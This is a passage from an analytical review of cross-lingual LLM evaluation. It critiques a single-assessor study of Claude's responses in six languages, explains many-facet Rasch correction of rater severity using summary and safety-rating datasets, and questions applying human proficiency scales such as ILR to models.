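Part of the gap comes from the languages themselves. German writes compound nouns as one word, so "gradient descent" becomes *Gradientenabstieg*. Norwegian does the same, which can make word counts misleading. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to five models in English and Norwegian. The Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions had 20 percent fewer words than the English answers to English questions, but 31 percent more tokens, the pieces into which a model's software splits text.

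The *European Parliament Proceedings Parallel Corpus 1996-2011* (2012) allows a rough correction, because it pairs the same proceedings in English and other languages. The third column of the table below gives the number of words each language uses in the parliamentary text per English word, and the last column divides Baluta's ratio by that number.

| Language | Mean words per response | Ratio to English | Ratio to English in parliamentary text | Ratio after correction |
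|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 266.4 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.22 |
| Italian | 239.0 | 1.12 | 0.95 | 1.17 |
| Spanish | 239.5 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Romanian | 219.8 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| German | 204.9 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| English | 213.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

French needs about 10 percent more words than German for the same parliamentary text, and adjusting for this shrinks the 30 percent gap to about 18 percent. The German responses no longer look short after adjustment and are slightly longer than the English ones. Parliamentary speeches aren't much like chatbot answers, and the small differences probably mean nothing, but the French responses still look long.

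It is hard to say more, because Baluta leaves the standard deviation column blank and reports no significance test. Some of her other percentages are based on very few responses. She notes that 75 percent of the French responses (27 of 36) used lists but only 63.9 percent of the German ones (23 of 36), and relates the German figure to the conventions of German academic writing.

### An ambiguous prompt

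One prompt reads, "They said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?" It leaves unclear who "they" are, what the event is and how the people know each other. In German, Claude asked for more information in all three runs before offering any guidance. In English it also pointed out the ambiguity, but more warmly, and offered to help once it knew more. In French it acknowledged that the situation was emotionally complicated, then gave reflective advice. In Spanish, Italian and Romanian, according to Baluta's results section, Claude chose an interpretation without saying so and gave practical advice, though in Romanian it first briefly noted that the answer depended on the context.

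This shows what an assessor can contribute. Baluta could describe how each response dealt with the missing information, which is the core of strategic adequacy, whereas the software could only detect that some responses were shorter than others.

She is less convincing on whether the responses were good. She attributes the German requests for clarification to a preference for precision, the French responses to a tolerance for ambiguity and the Spanish ones to directness, and concludes that the model was adapting to each culture. By that reasoning almost any response could count as appropriate, since one can usually find a national habit to match it. If a family has been told to stay away from a funeral, advice based on a wrong guess could make things worse in any language.

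Her account of the Spanish responses also changes. In the discussion, she writes that the Spanish-speaking user receives possible interpretations, several options and a request for clarification. A response can't do that and also settle silently on one interpretation. She may have been describing different runs, since she based her primary analysis on the first of the three. But if the Spanish runs differed that much, the variation within one language was about as large as the variation between languages that she wanted to explain. Baluta has published her data, so another assessor could check.

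### Noticing what is missing

Baluta considers her finding about mourning the most important one for companies that deploy these models. The prompt asked for meaningful ways to honor an elderly relative who had died. None of the Romanian responses mentioned the *parastas* (an Orthodox memorial service), *pomană* (food and goods given away in memory of the dead) or *colivă* (the sweet boiled wheat that mourners share). She describes the advice as a competent translation of an English template.

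To notice that the *parastas* is missing, a reader has to compare the response with a better one that includes it, whereas a misspelled word is visible on the page. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, build this comparison into their definition of erasure, the harm of leaving people or their perspectives out. Under their definition, anyone who claims that something has been erased must say what the better alternative would be and what knowledge the text ought to reflect. A person who learned excellent Romanian from textbooks but had never been to an Orthodox funeral might lack that knowledge and see nothing wrong with Claude's advice.

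The mourning prompt did not stand out in the software's results either. It scored 0.145 on the measure of shared letter sequences, in the middle of the 12 prompts. This supports Baluta's case better than the example she emphasizes, a Romanian paragraph about a rainy afternoon that had the lowest similarity to English in the study, at 0.037. She says that the software flagged the paragraph and that she recognized a Romanian literary style in it. But the rainy-afternoon prompt had the lowest average similarity of the 12 across all five non-English languages, at 0.049, so the Romanian score would probably have been low whatever the style. The mourning prompt also counts against her proposed division of labor, in which the software identifies responses to examine and the assessor interprets them. If she had read only the responses with unusual scores, she would probably have missed her main finding.

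It is harder to settle whether the omission was a fault. Not all Romanian speakers are Orthodox, and those who are may already know about the *parastas* and want other ideas. The responses did suggest telling neighbors and former colleagues about the death, and they put the dead person's faith first when discussing the ceremony. Romanian assessors could disagree about whether that was generic or tactful. Inserting Orthodox customs into every Romanian response would also risk stereotyping. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) counts simplified portrayals of a culture as erasure, along with outright omission. Baluta has a similar worry about Claude's explanations of neural networks, which used analogies to darts in German, wine tasting in Romanian and apartment prices in French.

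The omission also doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, gave models conversations with hints about the user's country, such as the name of a local shop, and then asked for a temperature, a distance or a price. The models could identify the country almost perfectly from one or two hints, but they often answered in the wrong units. In the larger models, instructions to work out the user's background first closed most of the gap between identifying the country and using its units. Claude may likewise be able to explain what a *parastas* is and still fail to mention it. Baluta could have tested this by asking Claude about the term directly, or by stating in the prompt that the family was Orthodox.

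Assessor training may not have made the difference. *TALES* (2025), a study of cultural misrepresentation in AI-written stories, relied on native residents of the regions concerned and called them "experts" because of their lived experience and command of the language. Baluta is both a native-level Romanian speaker and a certified assessor, so her study can't separate the effects of the two. Many Romanians with no training in testing would presumably have noticed at once that the *colivă* was missing. Training ought to add consistency, but her study has no evidence on that.

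### One assessor and no levels

Baluta designed the prompts, translated them and judged the responses herself. She acknowledges that official ILR ratings normally require two assessors. She says the lack of a second assessor matters most for the interpretations that depend heavily on her judgment, including the Romanian mourning finding, and recommends adding at least one certified assessor for each language.

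A second opinion might have changed some of the findings. In the Romanian paragraph about rain, umbrellas bloom on the sidewalks like mushrooms after rain. Baluta presents this simile as distinctly Romanian, one that no English original would have suggested. An Italian assessor might have pointed out that French, Italian and Spanish speakers also say that things spring up like mushrooms.

Using one person for all six languages has an advantage. If six different people had each judged one language, a severe German assessor could have made the German responses look worse than they were. But Baluta doesn't know the six cultures equally well. She rates her Romanian at 4+ and describes the translator of the prompts, evidently herself, as having at least 3+ in every language. An assessor will find the most omissions in the culture she knows best, so the Romanian gap may stand out partly because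 she could see it more easily. She also knew which language she was reading and had recorded her hypotheses about the prompts in advance, so she may have seen what she expected.

The more serious problem is that Baluta never answers her main question, whether Response Adequacy Levels vary by language. She reports no table of the levels and no level for any individual response. Her description of the analysis lists a script that produces a file of the scores, and her suggestions for future work mention measuring agreement on them, but the results section leaves them out. Readers therefore can't tell whether the Romanian responses scored lower than the English ones, or whether the scale can register a missing memorial service.

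Baluta rated her prompts on the ILR scale but reported no ratings for the responses, for which she used the framework only as a source of vocabulary and questions. The study demonstrates that one experienced assessor, reading a small set of responses closely, can find specific differences that might matter to users and that simple text statistics don't reveal or explain. This is useful for deciding what to put in a rubric, but it doesn't show that assessors can grade AI responses reliably, because the paper contains no response grades to compare.

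The demonstration also compares the assessor only with weak automated methods. Baluta's software produced surface counts and text overlap, and no AI judge read the responses. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) proposed a stronger method, which translates a model's responses and then compares their information and empathy across languages. There is some evidence that people would still notice more. In *DIWALI* (2025), which tested how well models adapt texts for Indian readers, AI judges scored cultural relevance about 0.5 to 2.5 points higher than human raters did, possibly because they gave too much credit for swapping in Indian names. But Baluta didn't compare the assessor with an AI judge, so she can't say what an assessor would add to a good one.

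### Are the explanations cultural?

Baluta's explanations go well beyond her observations. In response to the prompt about emotional support, only the German responses gave the phone number of a crisis line. She attributes this to German trust in institutions and the availability of such services in Germany, but France and Spain also have national suicide prevention lines. Another untested explanation for the Spanish responses is that about twenty countries use Spanish, and a crisis line in Spain would not help a caller in Peru.

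Chance could also explain the German requests for clarification, since they come from three runs of a single wording. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five earlier models questions from international opinion surveys and changed only trivial details, such as whether the answer options started with "very important" or "not at all important". These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Free-form advice may be steadier than multiple-choice answers, but a cultural explanation would be much more believable if the requests still appeared after several rewordings of the German prompt.

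A much larger study supports Baluta's broader claim that the language of a conversation affects what Claude says. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) analyzed 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with three models, including Sonnet 4.6, and controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. Claude's responses leaned most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most toward rigor in English and Russian. The balance between depth and brevity was among the more stable features across languages. This gives little support to the idea that some language communities get much fuller answers, although the study measured expressed values rather than length.

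Anthropic is more cautious than Baluta about causes. Its researchers say they don't know what produces the differences, but suggest that the training data for some languages may contain more professional writing. If German were one of those languages, a preference for precision in German responses might reflect the manuals and contracts in the data rather than how Germans talk to friends. The researchers also don't know how much of the variation is desirable. The Decoder pointed out a weakness in their method, which is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the values and Anthropic couldn't fully rule out that the labeling itself varied by language.

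### The nearest thing to a replication

No one seems to have published a replication of Baluta's study or a reply to it. The closest counterpart is *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, September 2026), an Arabic study that collected responses from six models to 1,623 prompts on subjects such as religion, family and politics. Three native speakers, usually from different regions, rated the cultural appropriateness of each response from 1 to 5 and had to explain every rating in writing.

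These raters noticed the kind of fault Baluta describes. When they gave Google's Gemini 3.1 low scores, they cited a secular or Western framing in 28 percent of their explanations, excessive neutrality in 18 percent, and errors of fact or scripture in only 6 percent. The responses were mostly accurate but written from somebody else's point of view. Adding one sentence that told Gemini to answer from Arab cultural norms raised its average score from 3.84 to 4.57, according to a scoring model trained on the human ratings. So Gemini could apparently supply the expected framing when asked, as Claude may have been able to supply the Romanian rites.

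The Arabic study is good evidence that people from a culture, and not just one gifted assessor, can find pragmatic faults in accurate responses. It is weaker evidence that the graders should be language assessors. The raters had guidelines, a rubric and sample ratings to calibrate on, but they were native speakers rather than certified testers, and they didn't use the ILR scale. Their agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean that they always gave the same score. On the most contested prompts, some raters gave a response 1 and others gave it 5, with coherent reasons on both sides. Certified assessors might agree more often, or they might split in the same way because their communities are divided.

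*JuICE* (2026) has a design that would address the lack of a second assessor. Forty-four native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh looked for cultural and linguistic errors in AI responses. Two of them read each response independently, highlighted the words they thought were wrong, and explained why. Each then checked what the other had marked, and an error entered the final dataset only if every human who checked it agreed. Two Romanian assessors could review Claude's advice on mourning this way, but they would need a separate place to record omissions, because if the advice leaves out the *parastas*, there are no words to highlight.

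## The case for keeping the rater statistics and building a new scale

A company that grades AI responses could keep the statistics that language testers use on their raters but drop the ILR levels. It would write its own criteria for qualities such as strategic adequacy, have several people score some of the same responses, and adjust the scores for raters who are harsher than the rest. Several measurement researchers recommend something like this for AI evaluation, though they don't discuss the ILR scale. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) argues that people who rate AI output make the same kinds of error as people who rate essays. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish want developers to stop treating human ratings as the truth and to correct them with statistical models that testing companies already use.

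Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suspect that rater errors do more damage in AI evaluation than in large-scale testing. Large testing companies have big pools of trained raters, many with long careers in scoring, and some research has found few large severity effects among them. AI developers often recruit from crowdsourcing sites or hire specialists for a single project. If only five people rate a system, one harsh rater can noticeably lower its score. Better recruitment and training should come first, but they are expensive, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish concentrate on correcting the scores afterward.

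Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, think the same methods can work whether an AI system is taking the test, judging another system or rating human writing, as long as someone defines the construct first. Their test case is a scale of hatefulness for social media comments that runs from supportive speech through insult and dehumanization to calls for genocide. Ten questions cover different parts of that range.

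A scale for sociocultural fit would need similar preparation. Its designers might propose that using the right form of address is easy, setting a suitable tone for a bereaved reader is harder, and mentioning the customs that reader would expect is harder still. They would write a criterion for each, test them on a pilot set of responses, and revise any criteria that didn't work.

### The many-facet Rasch model

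The statistical model behind most of this work grew out of one that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised for tests with right and wrong answers. In his model, the log-odds of a right answer equal the examinee's ability minus the question's difficulty. The model uses log-odds because they can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A 50 percent chance has log-odds of 0, and a 73 percent chance has odds of about 2.7 to 1 and log-odds of about 1. The unit of log-odds is the logit.

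Ratings need two more terms. The score depends on who gives it, so the many-facet version, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989, also subtracts the rater's severity. And most rubrics have more than two categories, with some steps harder than others. Raters may hand out 3s freely but hesitate over a 4. The model therefore takes each pair of adjacent categories and subtracts a threshold for the step between them:

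$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \rho - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the chance that the rater gives the higher category and $P_{k-1}$ the chance of the lower one. The quality of the response is $\theta$, the difficulty of the criterion is $\delta$, the rater's severity is $\rho$, and the threshold is $\tau_k$.

In an invented example, a response with a quality of 1.0 is scored on a criterion with a difficulty of 0.5, at a step whose threshold is 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.0. If this rater is choosing between the two categories at that step, the chance of the higher one is about 73 percent. For a harsh rater with a severity of 0.7 scoring the same response, the log-odds are 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.7 − 0 = −0.2, and the chance falls to about 45 percent.

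The gap between the two raters adds up across a scale's thresholds. Suppose the rubric has four categories, with thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. On average, the lenient rater would give this response 3.2 and the harsh rater 2.3. If the lenient rater scored one company's system and the harsh rater scored an equally good rival, the first system would look almost a point better.

Severity can be estimated without knowing the true quality of a response. Quality, difficulty and threshold are the same in both raters' equations, so subtracting one equation from the other cancels them and leaves the 1.2 logits between the two raters. Every response that both of them score, good or bad, is evidence about how much harsher one is than the other. In practice, software searches for the values of all the terms that best explain the full set of ratings.

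The analysis also needs a zero point, because adding 1 to the quality of every response and 1 to the severity of every rater would leave the predicted ratings unchanged. Researchers usually set an average, such as the average severity, to zero. A quality of 1.0 is therefore a position relative to the other responses and raters in the analysis, unlike an ILR level 3, which has a written description.

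### Fit, thresholds and overlap

Once the software has estimated a rater's severity, it can predict that rater's scores and compare them with the actual ones. Fit statistics summarize the differences in a number that should be close to 1. A rater whose value is well above 1 is erratic, perhaps giving high scores to responses that everyone else thinks are weak. A rater whose value is well below 1 is too predictable, for example giving almost everything a 3. The two versions are called infit and outfit, and outfit is more sensitive to isolated unexpected scores. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 to 1.5 as a common acceptable range and 0.7 to 1.3 for high-stakes uses.

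A harsh rater can have good fit, because consistent harshness is easy to predict and subtract. Fit statistics would also have helped with the engineering test in Oman, because examiners who rank scripts in opposite orders can be equally severe but will fit badly.

Thresholds show whether raters can use all the categories. They should rise from one step to the next. If the threshold is 0.8 for the step from "poor" to "fair" and −0.8 for the step from "fair" to "good", then "fair" is not the most likely rating at any level of quality, and raters in effect jump from "poor" to "good". Thresholds can be out of order even when raters mostly agree, as Sachdeva and Boudol found with AI raters on a question about violence.

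Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater a separate set of thresholds, which lets them measure centrality, the habit of staying in the middle of the scale. Someone who almost never gives a 1 or a 7 has thresholds that lie far apart, because it takes an extreme response to push the score out of the middle. (One sentence in their paper has this backwards, but the rule they apply is right.)

None of this works unless raters score some of the same responses. If one person scores only system A and another scores only system B, and A averages a point higher, then A may be better or its rater may be more lenient. Collecting more ratings in the same way wouldn't show which. If both people also scored the same twenty responses, the analysis could estimate how much they differ in leniency. Two raters who have no responses in common can still be compared if a third rater shares some with each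 of them.

The hate speech scale shows that this approach can work with thousands of raters. Its creators had 11,143 people rate about 50,000 comments, and linked the ratings through a reference set of 70 comments that each received more than 200 ratings. AI evaluations often have much less overlap between raters. *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study of AI tutors in which only 9 of 40 conversations had two or more raters.

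The FBI's translation raters score the same exams independently, so the FBI could estimate their severity from the records it already has. Records from FSI's 2020 consensus procedure would contain little evidence of which rater was harsher.

### OpenAI's summaries, scored again

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on ratings that OpenAI released with a 2020 study of summarization. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, factual accuracy, coverage of the important content and overall quality. The paper compares 19 systems, 17 of which are AI models. The other two are a set of summaries written by people and a method that copies the first three sentences of each article. The largest model had 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

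At least two people rated each of 371 summaries, and they didn't agree very well. Weighted kappa was .50 for factual accuracy, .48 for coverage, .47 for overall quality and .31 for coherence. Federal testers agreed much more closely in the pilot of the new ILR speaking descriptions, but they had a far wider range of performances to score. Most of the summaries received high scores, and kappa tends to be low when nearly everything gets the same score. On factual accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5 percent of the time.

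The criteria may explain part of the difference between .50 and .31. The accuracy rubric caps the score at 5 for any summary that contains something not in the article. Under the coherence rubric, raters judge whether the summary is easy to understand and free of English errors, and they decide for themselves how much a clumsy sentence matters. This rubric also doesn't quite measure discourse coherence, because a summary could lose points for grammar even if its parts connected well.

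The Rasch analysis identified three raters as consistently lenient and three others, numbers 4, 10 and 12, as mostly severe. Rater 10 also showed strong centrality, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish flag this rater for a closer look. But they also name raters 4, 10 and 12 as exceptions to the general habit of giving 7s. These three may have been too harsh, or they may have been the only raters using the scale to tell good summaries from adequate ones. Someone has to read the summaries to find out, because the analysis can show only that a rater is unusual.

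Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking of the AI models. On raw averages, the best was T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on example summaries, followed by another model trained the same way and then one that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Two of the human-feedback models ranked higher on the adjusted scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that a developer who relied on raw averages might choose the wrong system.

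### Were the systems on the same scale?

The new ranking compares the systems' adjusted scores with one another, and it is doubtful that this comparison is valid. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model separately for each of the 19 systems. They tried a joint model with the system as an extra term, but the software couldn't estimate it. Each analysis has its own zero point, and the paper describes no step that aligns them.

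Whether this matters depends on how they set the zero. If they set the average quality to zero in each analysis, as Shin and colleagues do for their single analysis, every system would average zero and the systems couldn't be ranked. Since the systems' averages differ, they may have set the raters' average severity to zero instead, but they don't say. In that case, a system with a harsh panel would have a different zero from one with a lenient panel, and the analysis would fail to remove the effect of differences in panel severity, as it was meant to.

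The panels may have been similar, since most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. That would bring the zero points closer together. But a harsh rater who scores every system lowers all their scores by about the same amount, so severity would probably not have reordered the systems much, and correcting for it would change little.

At least part of the reordering didn't come from correcting the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a simpler model with no rater terms, again one system at a time, and the human-feedback system had already overtaken the second-placed system in those results. The data were also thin for the model that did correct for raters. Spread evenly, 6,312 ratings come to about 22 for each combination of rater and system, and the model had to estimate six thresholds for each combination.

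A single analysis of all the summaries would avoid the problem. Researchers can estimate the quality of every summary on one scale and then average the results for each system, so the model doesn't need a term for the system. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted a joint model of this kind to human ratings of 1,600 summaries from 16 systems, though they were studying AI judges and didn't rank the systems. The raters were three experts and five crowd workers, and the estimates separated good summaries from bad ones with a reliability of 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

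If separate analyses are unavoidable, researchers can link them through something the analyses share. Sachdeva and Boudol did this to compare a scale based on human ratings with one based on AI ratings. They shifted one scale until a chosen question had the same difficulty on both, then compared the rest.

Some comparisons don't need a link. Cong and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people and AI judges had trouble with the same summaries, and they got similar answers whether they analyzed the two groups separately or together. They were comparing patterns, which stay the same when a whole scale shifts up or down, but such a shift can change a ranking of systems. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. Their detection of unusual raters is better supported than their ranking, because Rater 10 stood out in many of the separate analyses.

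### Two experts and a programming tutor

Shin and colleagues studied responses much closer to everyday chatbot use, in 249 exchanges between students in a C++ course and CodeHelp, an AI tutor designed to help with errors without giving away the solution. They also wrote their own criteria, adapting a tutoring framework and adding separate criteria for locating the student's mistake and giving accurate guidance. Two experts trained on sample responses, compared their scores on 20 exchanges, and then judged all 249 on five criteria.

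The two raters' severities were −0.036 and +0.036. When "yes" and "no" are equally likely, that difference changes the probability of a "yes" by less than two percentage points, so there was practically nothing to correct. Training may explain the similarity, though it could also be luck. The raters said "yes" about equally often but not always to the same exchanges, and the paper reports low to moderate kappas for their agreement.

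The paper's main conclusion is that the tutor had most trouble diagnosing mistakes. The experts' own judgments point elsewhere.

| Criterion | "Yes" from expert 1 | "Yes" from expert 2 | Estimated difficulty (logits) | Chance of "yes" implied by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 53% | 51% | 1.52 | 19% |
| Locates the mistake | 54% | 48% | 1.55 | 18% |
| Provides relevant guidance | 41% | 39% | 0.00 | 50% |
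| Guidance is accurate | 89% | 88% | −1.58 | 82% |
| Next steps are correct | 83% | 87% | −1.49 | 81% |

Both experts said "yes" least often to relevant guidance, yet diagnosis comes out much harder in the model. When two raters judge every exchange on every criterion, the criterion with the fewest "yes" answers should come out hardest. The last column applies to students who gave the tutor too little information, but by the paper's estimates, enough information adds only about four to eight percentage points, which can't explain the gap between 19 and 53 percent. The estimates or their labels may be wrong, and until someone finds the mistake, the raw percentages are the safer guide.

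The study also leaves out the situation that matters most for strategic adequacy. CodeHelp gave no response when it decided a student had provided too little information, and Shin and colleagues excluded those cases. The experts judged that only about 5 percent of the remaining exchanges had too little information. The data therefore can't show whether the tutor asks good questions when it needs more information.

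### When raters disagree about harm

Niu and colleagues applied the Rasch model to ratings of whether a chatbot's conversations were safe. The ratings come from DICES, a public collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Its creators deliberately recruited raters of different genders and ethnic backgrounds. Niu and colleagues randomly sampled five raters and 100 conversations, and used six safety questions answered "no", "unsure" or "yes".

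The raters' severities ranged from −0.83 to 1.66, a gap of 2.49 logits. For the same conversation and question, the odds of choosing the higher of two adjacent answers were about 12 times as great for the rater at one end as for the rater at the other. Pairs of raters gave identical answers between 28 and 63 percent of the time. But all five had good infit, between 0.89 and 1.16, so each was applying a fairly steady standard, even though low agreement alone would have suggested carelessness.

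"Severity" is a confusing word here because "yes" means the conversation was harmful. The "most severe" rater was the least willing to say "yes" and so found the least harm. If a company dropped this rater for being too strict, it would lose its most permissive safety rater.

The analysis also found that "unsure" was not the most likely answer at any level of harm. That fits the wider dataset, in which only 6 percent of overall ratings were "unsure" (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). Niu and colleagues suggest removing the option or defining it better. Graders of appropriateness should probably run the same check before offering a middle category such as "partly appropriate".

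*DICES Dataset* explains that the overall rating, one of the six questions, was derived from the rater's answers to the detailed questions and counts a conversation as unsafe if any of them was "yes". Niu and colleagues report that raters said "yes" most readily on the overall rating, but this was almost inevitable. Including it also counts the same judgments twice, but the Rasch model assumes that each criterion adds its own evidence.

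They also found that the six questions didn't measure a single quality. This is a problem because the model gives each conversation only one quality score. A company that scored strategic adequacy, discourse coherence and sociocultural fit would have the same problem if a response could be high on one and low on another. It could analyze each trait separately, but it would then need several criteria or several raters for each one.

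Niu and colleagues don't think the differences between these raters are necessarily errors. People from different backgrounds can reasonably disagree about what is harmful, and DICES exists to record those disagreements. A severity correction estimates the rating that a panel member of average severity would have given. If four of five raters come from one community, the average mostly reflects that community, and the correction treats the fifth person's standard as a deviation.

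The correction is also too simple for some disagreements, since it subtracts the same amount from every score a rater gives. The Arabic-speaking raters who gave the same response a 1 and a 5 may have been equally strict overall and have disagreed only about religion. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes newer models that let severity shift or allow some raters to be less consistent than others. Researchers in the stricter Rasch tradition, including Sachdeva and Boudol, prefer to keep the model fixed and treat bad fit as information about the raters or the criteria. Their approach makes sense for sociocultural fit, because if some raters are harsh only about responses on mourning, the company needs to find out why, and a more flexible model might adjust for the difference without explaining it.

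### Errors that all the raters share

Suppose five raters who know nothing about Orthodox funerals score the Romanian advice on honoring a dead grandmother, and each gives it 4 out of 4. The Rasch analysis would estimate a high quality for the response and flag none of the raters. A sixth rater who noticed the missing *parastas* and gave it a 2 would look harsh or erratic. The model compares raters only with each other, so a mistake they all make becomes part of the estimated quality.

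The same thing happens if every rater is too impressed by long answers. Longer responses would get higher quality estimates, and no amount of overlap between the raters would reveal the reason. If every rater is equally harsh on every response, the damage is smaller because the ranking of the systems doesn't change, though the harshness would still matter if the company had set a passing score.

The model also cannot show that the criteria are the right ones. Raters could agree almost perfectly on whether a response uses the formal pronoun throughout, and the analysis would look excellent, but the criterion would give a high score to a stiffly formal letter to a child. In Bachman and Palmer's assessment use argument, rater statistics support the step from a performance to a score. The next step is from the score to a claim about how well the response suits its readers, and it needs evidence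 from outside the ratings, such as whether those readers find the high-scoring responses fitting.

The model can sometimes show that the designers were wrong. If they expected the mention of customs to be harder than the form of address, and the pilot results showed the opposite, they would have to rethink the criteria or their theory. But the expected order could appear even if the designers were wrong, for example because raters had inferred from the rubric which criterion was supposed to be hard.

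An anchor set is a group of responses with agreed scores, like the samples that agencies use for calibration. It lets the company compare its raters with a standard from outside the panel. If the agreed score for the mourning advice were 2, all five raters would be too generous and the sixth would be right. But this only works if whoever set the score knew about the *parastas*.

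## The case against putting models on a human proficiency scale

Suppose two Romanian assessors agreed that a letter was the work of a level 3 writer. If a person wrote it, an employer could fairly assume that they can also decline an invitation or leave a note for a neighbor, but the employer would have much less reason to assume this of a model. The inference depends on how language abilities correlate in people, and nobody has shown that they correlate the same way in models.

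*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) makes the general version of this argument. It discusses intelligence and personality tests, but its reasoning also applies to the ILR scale. Test developers try out questions on a sample of people, estimate how strongly each answer reflects the trait, and replace the questions that work badly. The scores then have a known meaning only for the population that the sample represents. The paper compares giving such a test to a model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number but a zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

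The property that has to carry over is called measurement invariance. A test has it if examinees with the same amount of the trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually check this with a simple model of each answer:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i \xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\xi$ is the examinee's trait, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The loading, $\lambda_i$, is how much the score changes per unit change in the trait. If the loadings differ between two groups, the same total score can correspond to different trait levels in each group.

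Sühr and colleagues compare people with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on a personality question about being inventive. Among 470 people, the question had a loading of .60 on open-mindedness, which means the trait explained 36 percent of the variation in answers (the square of the loading). When GPT-4 took the test 100 times, the loading was .25, so the trait explained only about 6 percent.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the human figures come from differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figures come from random differences between runs of one model. One person who took the test 100 times might not reproduce the human pattern either. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. Researchers could instead test many models, but it isn't clear what a representative sample would be, because thousands of published models derive from a few originals.

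The evidence on whether test scores predict models' behavior is more persuasive. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality. According to Sühr and colleagues, it found that models' scores poorly predicted how the models ranked on related practical tasks. An ILR level could fail in the same way if models with higher levels didn't handle users' requests any better.

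The strongest form of the argument, made by Sühr and colleagues, is that anyone who uses a human test on a model has to show that the scores mean the same thing as they do for humans. People who report such scores rarely try. Sühr and colleagues don't claim to know that models lack the traits these tests are meant to measure.

No one seems to have published a reply to these arguments. The closest opposing paper, *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, recommends borrowing methods from human psychometrics, mainly tests that adapt to the examinee. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A developer can use the methods of human testing without its questions or scales, although giving a model an ILR level does mean using a human scale.

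### Does a high level imply the lower ones?

The Interagency Language Roundtable's *Pre-2020 ILR Skill Level Descriptors for Speaking, Listening, Reading and Writing* state that each base level "implies control" of what the previous levels require. The Roundtable softens this to "typically implies" in its revised descriptions of writing, which match a chatbot's responses more closely. Its self-assessment for speakers follows the same principle, since a person starts at level 1 and moves up only after answering "yes" to every statement at that level.

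Assuming that each level of proficiency includes the ones below it saves testers a lot of work, because someone who can defend an economic policy in Spanish can almost certainly order lunch in it. Some historians read and write scholarly French but can't buy a train ticket, but most people learn everyday language before abstract argument. A model learns from text, which includes plenty of essays and reports, while much everyday courtesy happens in conversations that nobody writes down, so the model could easily be good at defending a policy but bad at ordering lunch.

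*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often refuse offers at first and insist on paying after a host or driver has waived the bill. In one of its 450 role-plays, a boss pouring coffee offers an employee a cup, and the employee should initially decline. Five models responded appropriately in 76 to 93 percent of situations that called for directness, but in only 34 to 42 percent of those that called for *taarof*, compared with 81.8 percent for native Persian speakers.

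The models lacked knowledge of an Iranian custom, though their failures look like failures at the bottom of the scale because a beginner knows enough words to refuse coffee. The scenarios were in English, and people with no Iranian background, who also didn't know the custom, did no better than the models, at 42.3 percent. Asking in Persian helped every model, and raised DeepSeek V3 from 36.6 to 68.6 percent. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Gohari Sadr and colleagues also didn't test the same models on abstract argument, so their study can't show whether models that fail at these easy tasks succeed at harder ones. Baluta's findings hint at that pattern, since Claude wrote literary Romanian prose but left the Orthodox rites out of its advice on mourning.

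Other researchers have compared what people and models find difficult, with mixed results:

- In *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic linguistic knowledge, the median model answered 58 percent of the easy questions correctly, 50 percent of the medium ones and 54 percent of the hard ones. On syntax, accuracy did fall steadily with difficulty.
- NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency, analyzed 22 models on difficult science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to what the models found hard. NIST notes that the labels might also be wrong for people.
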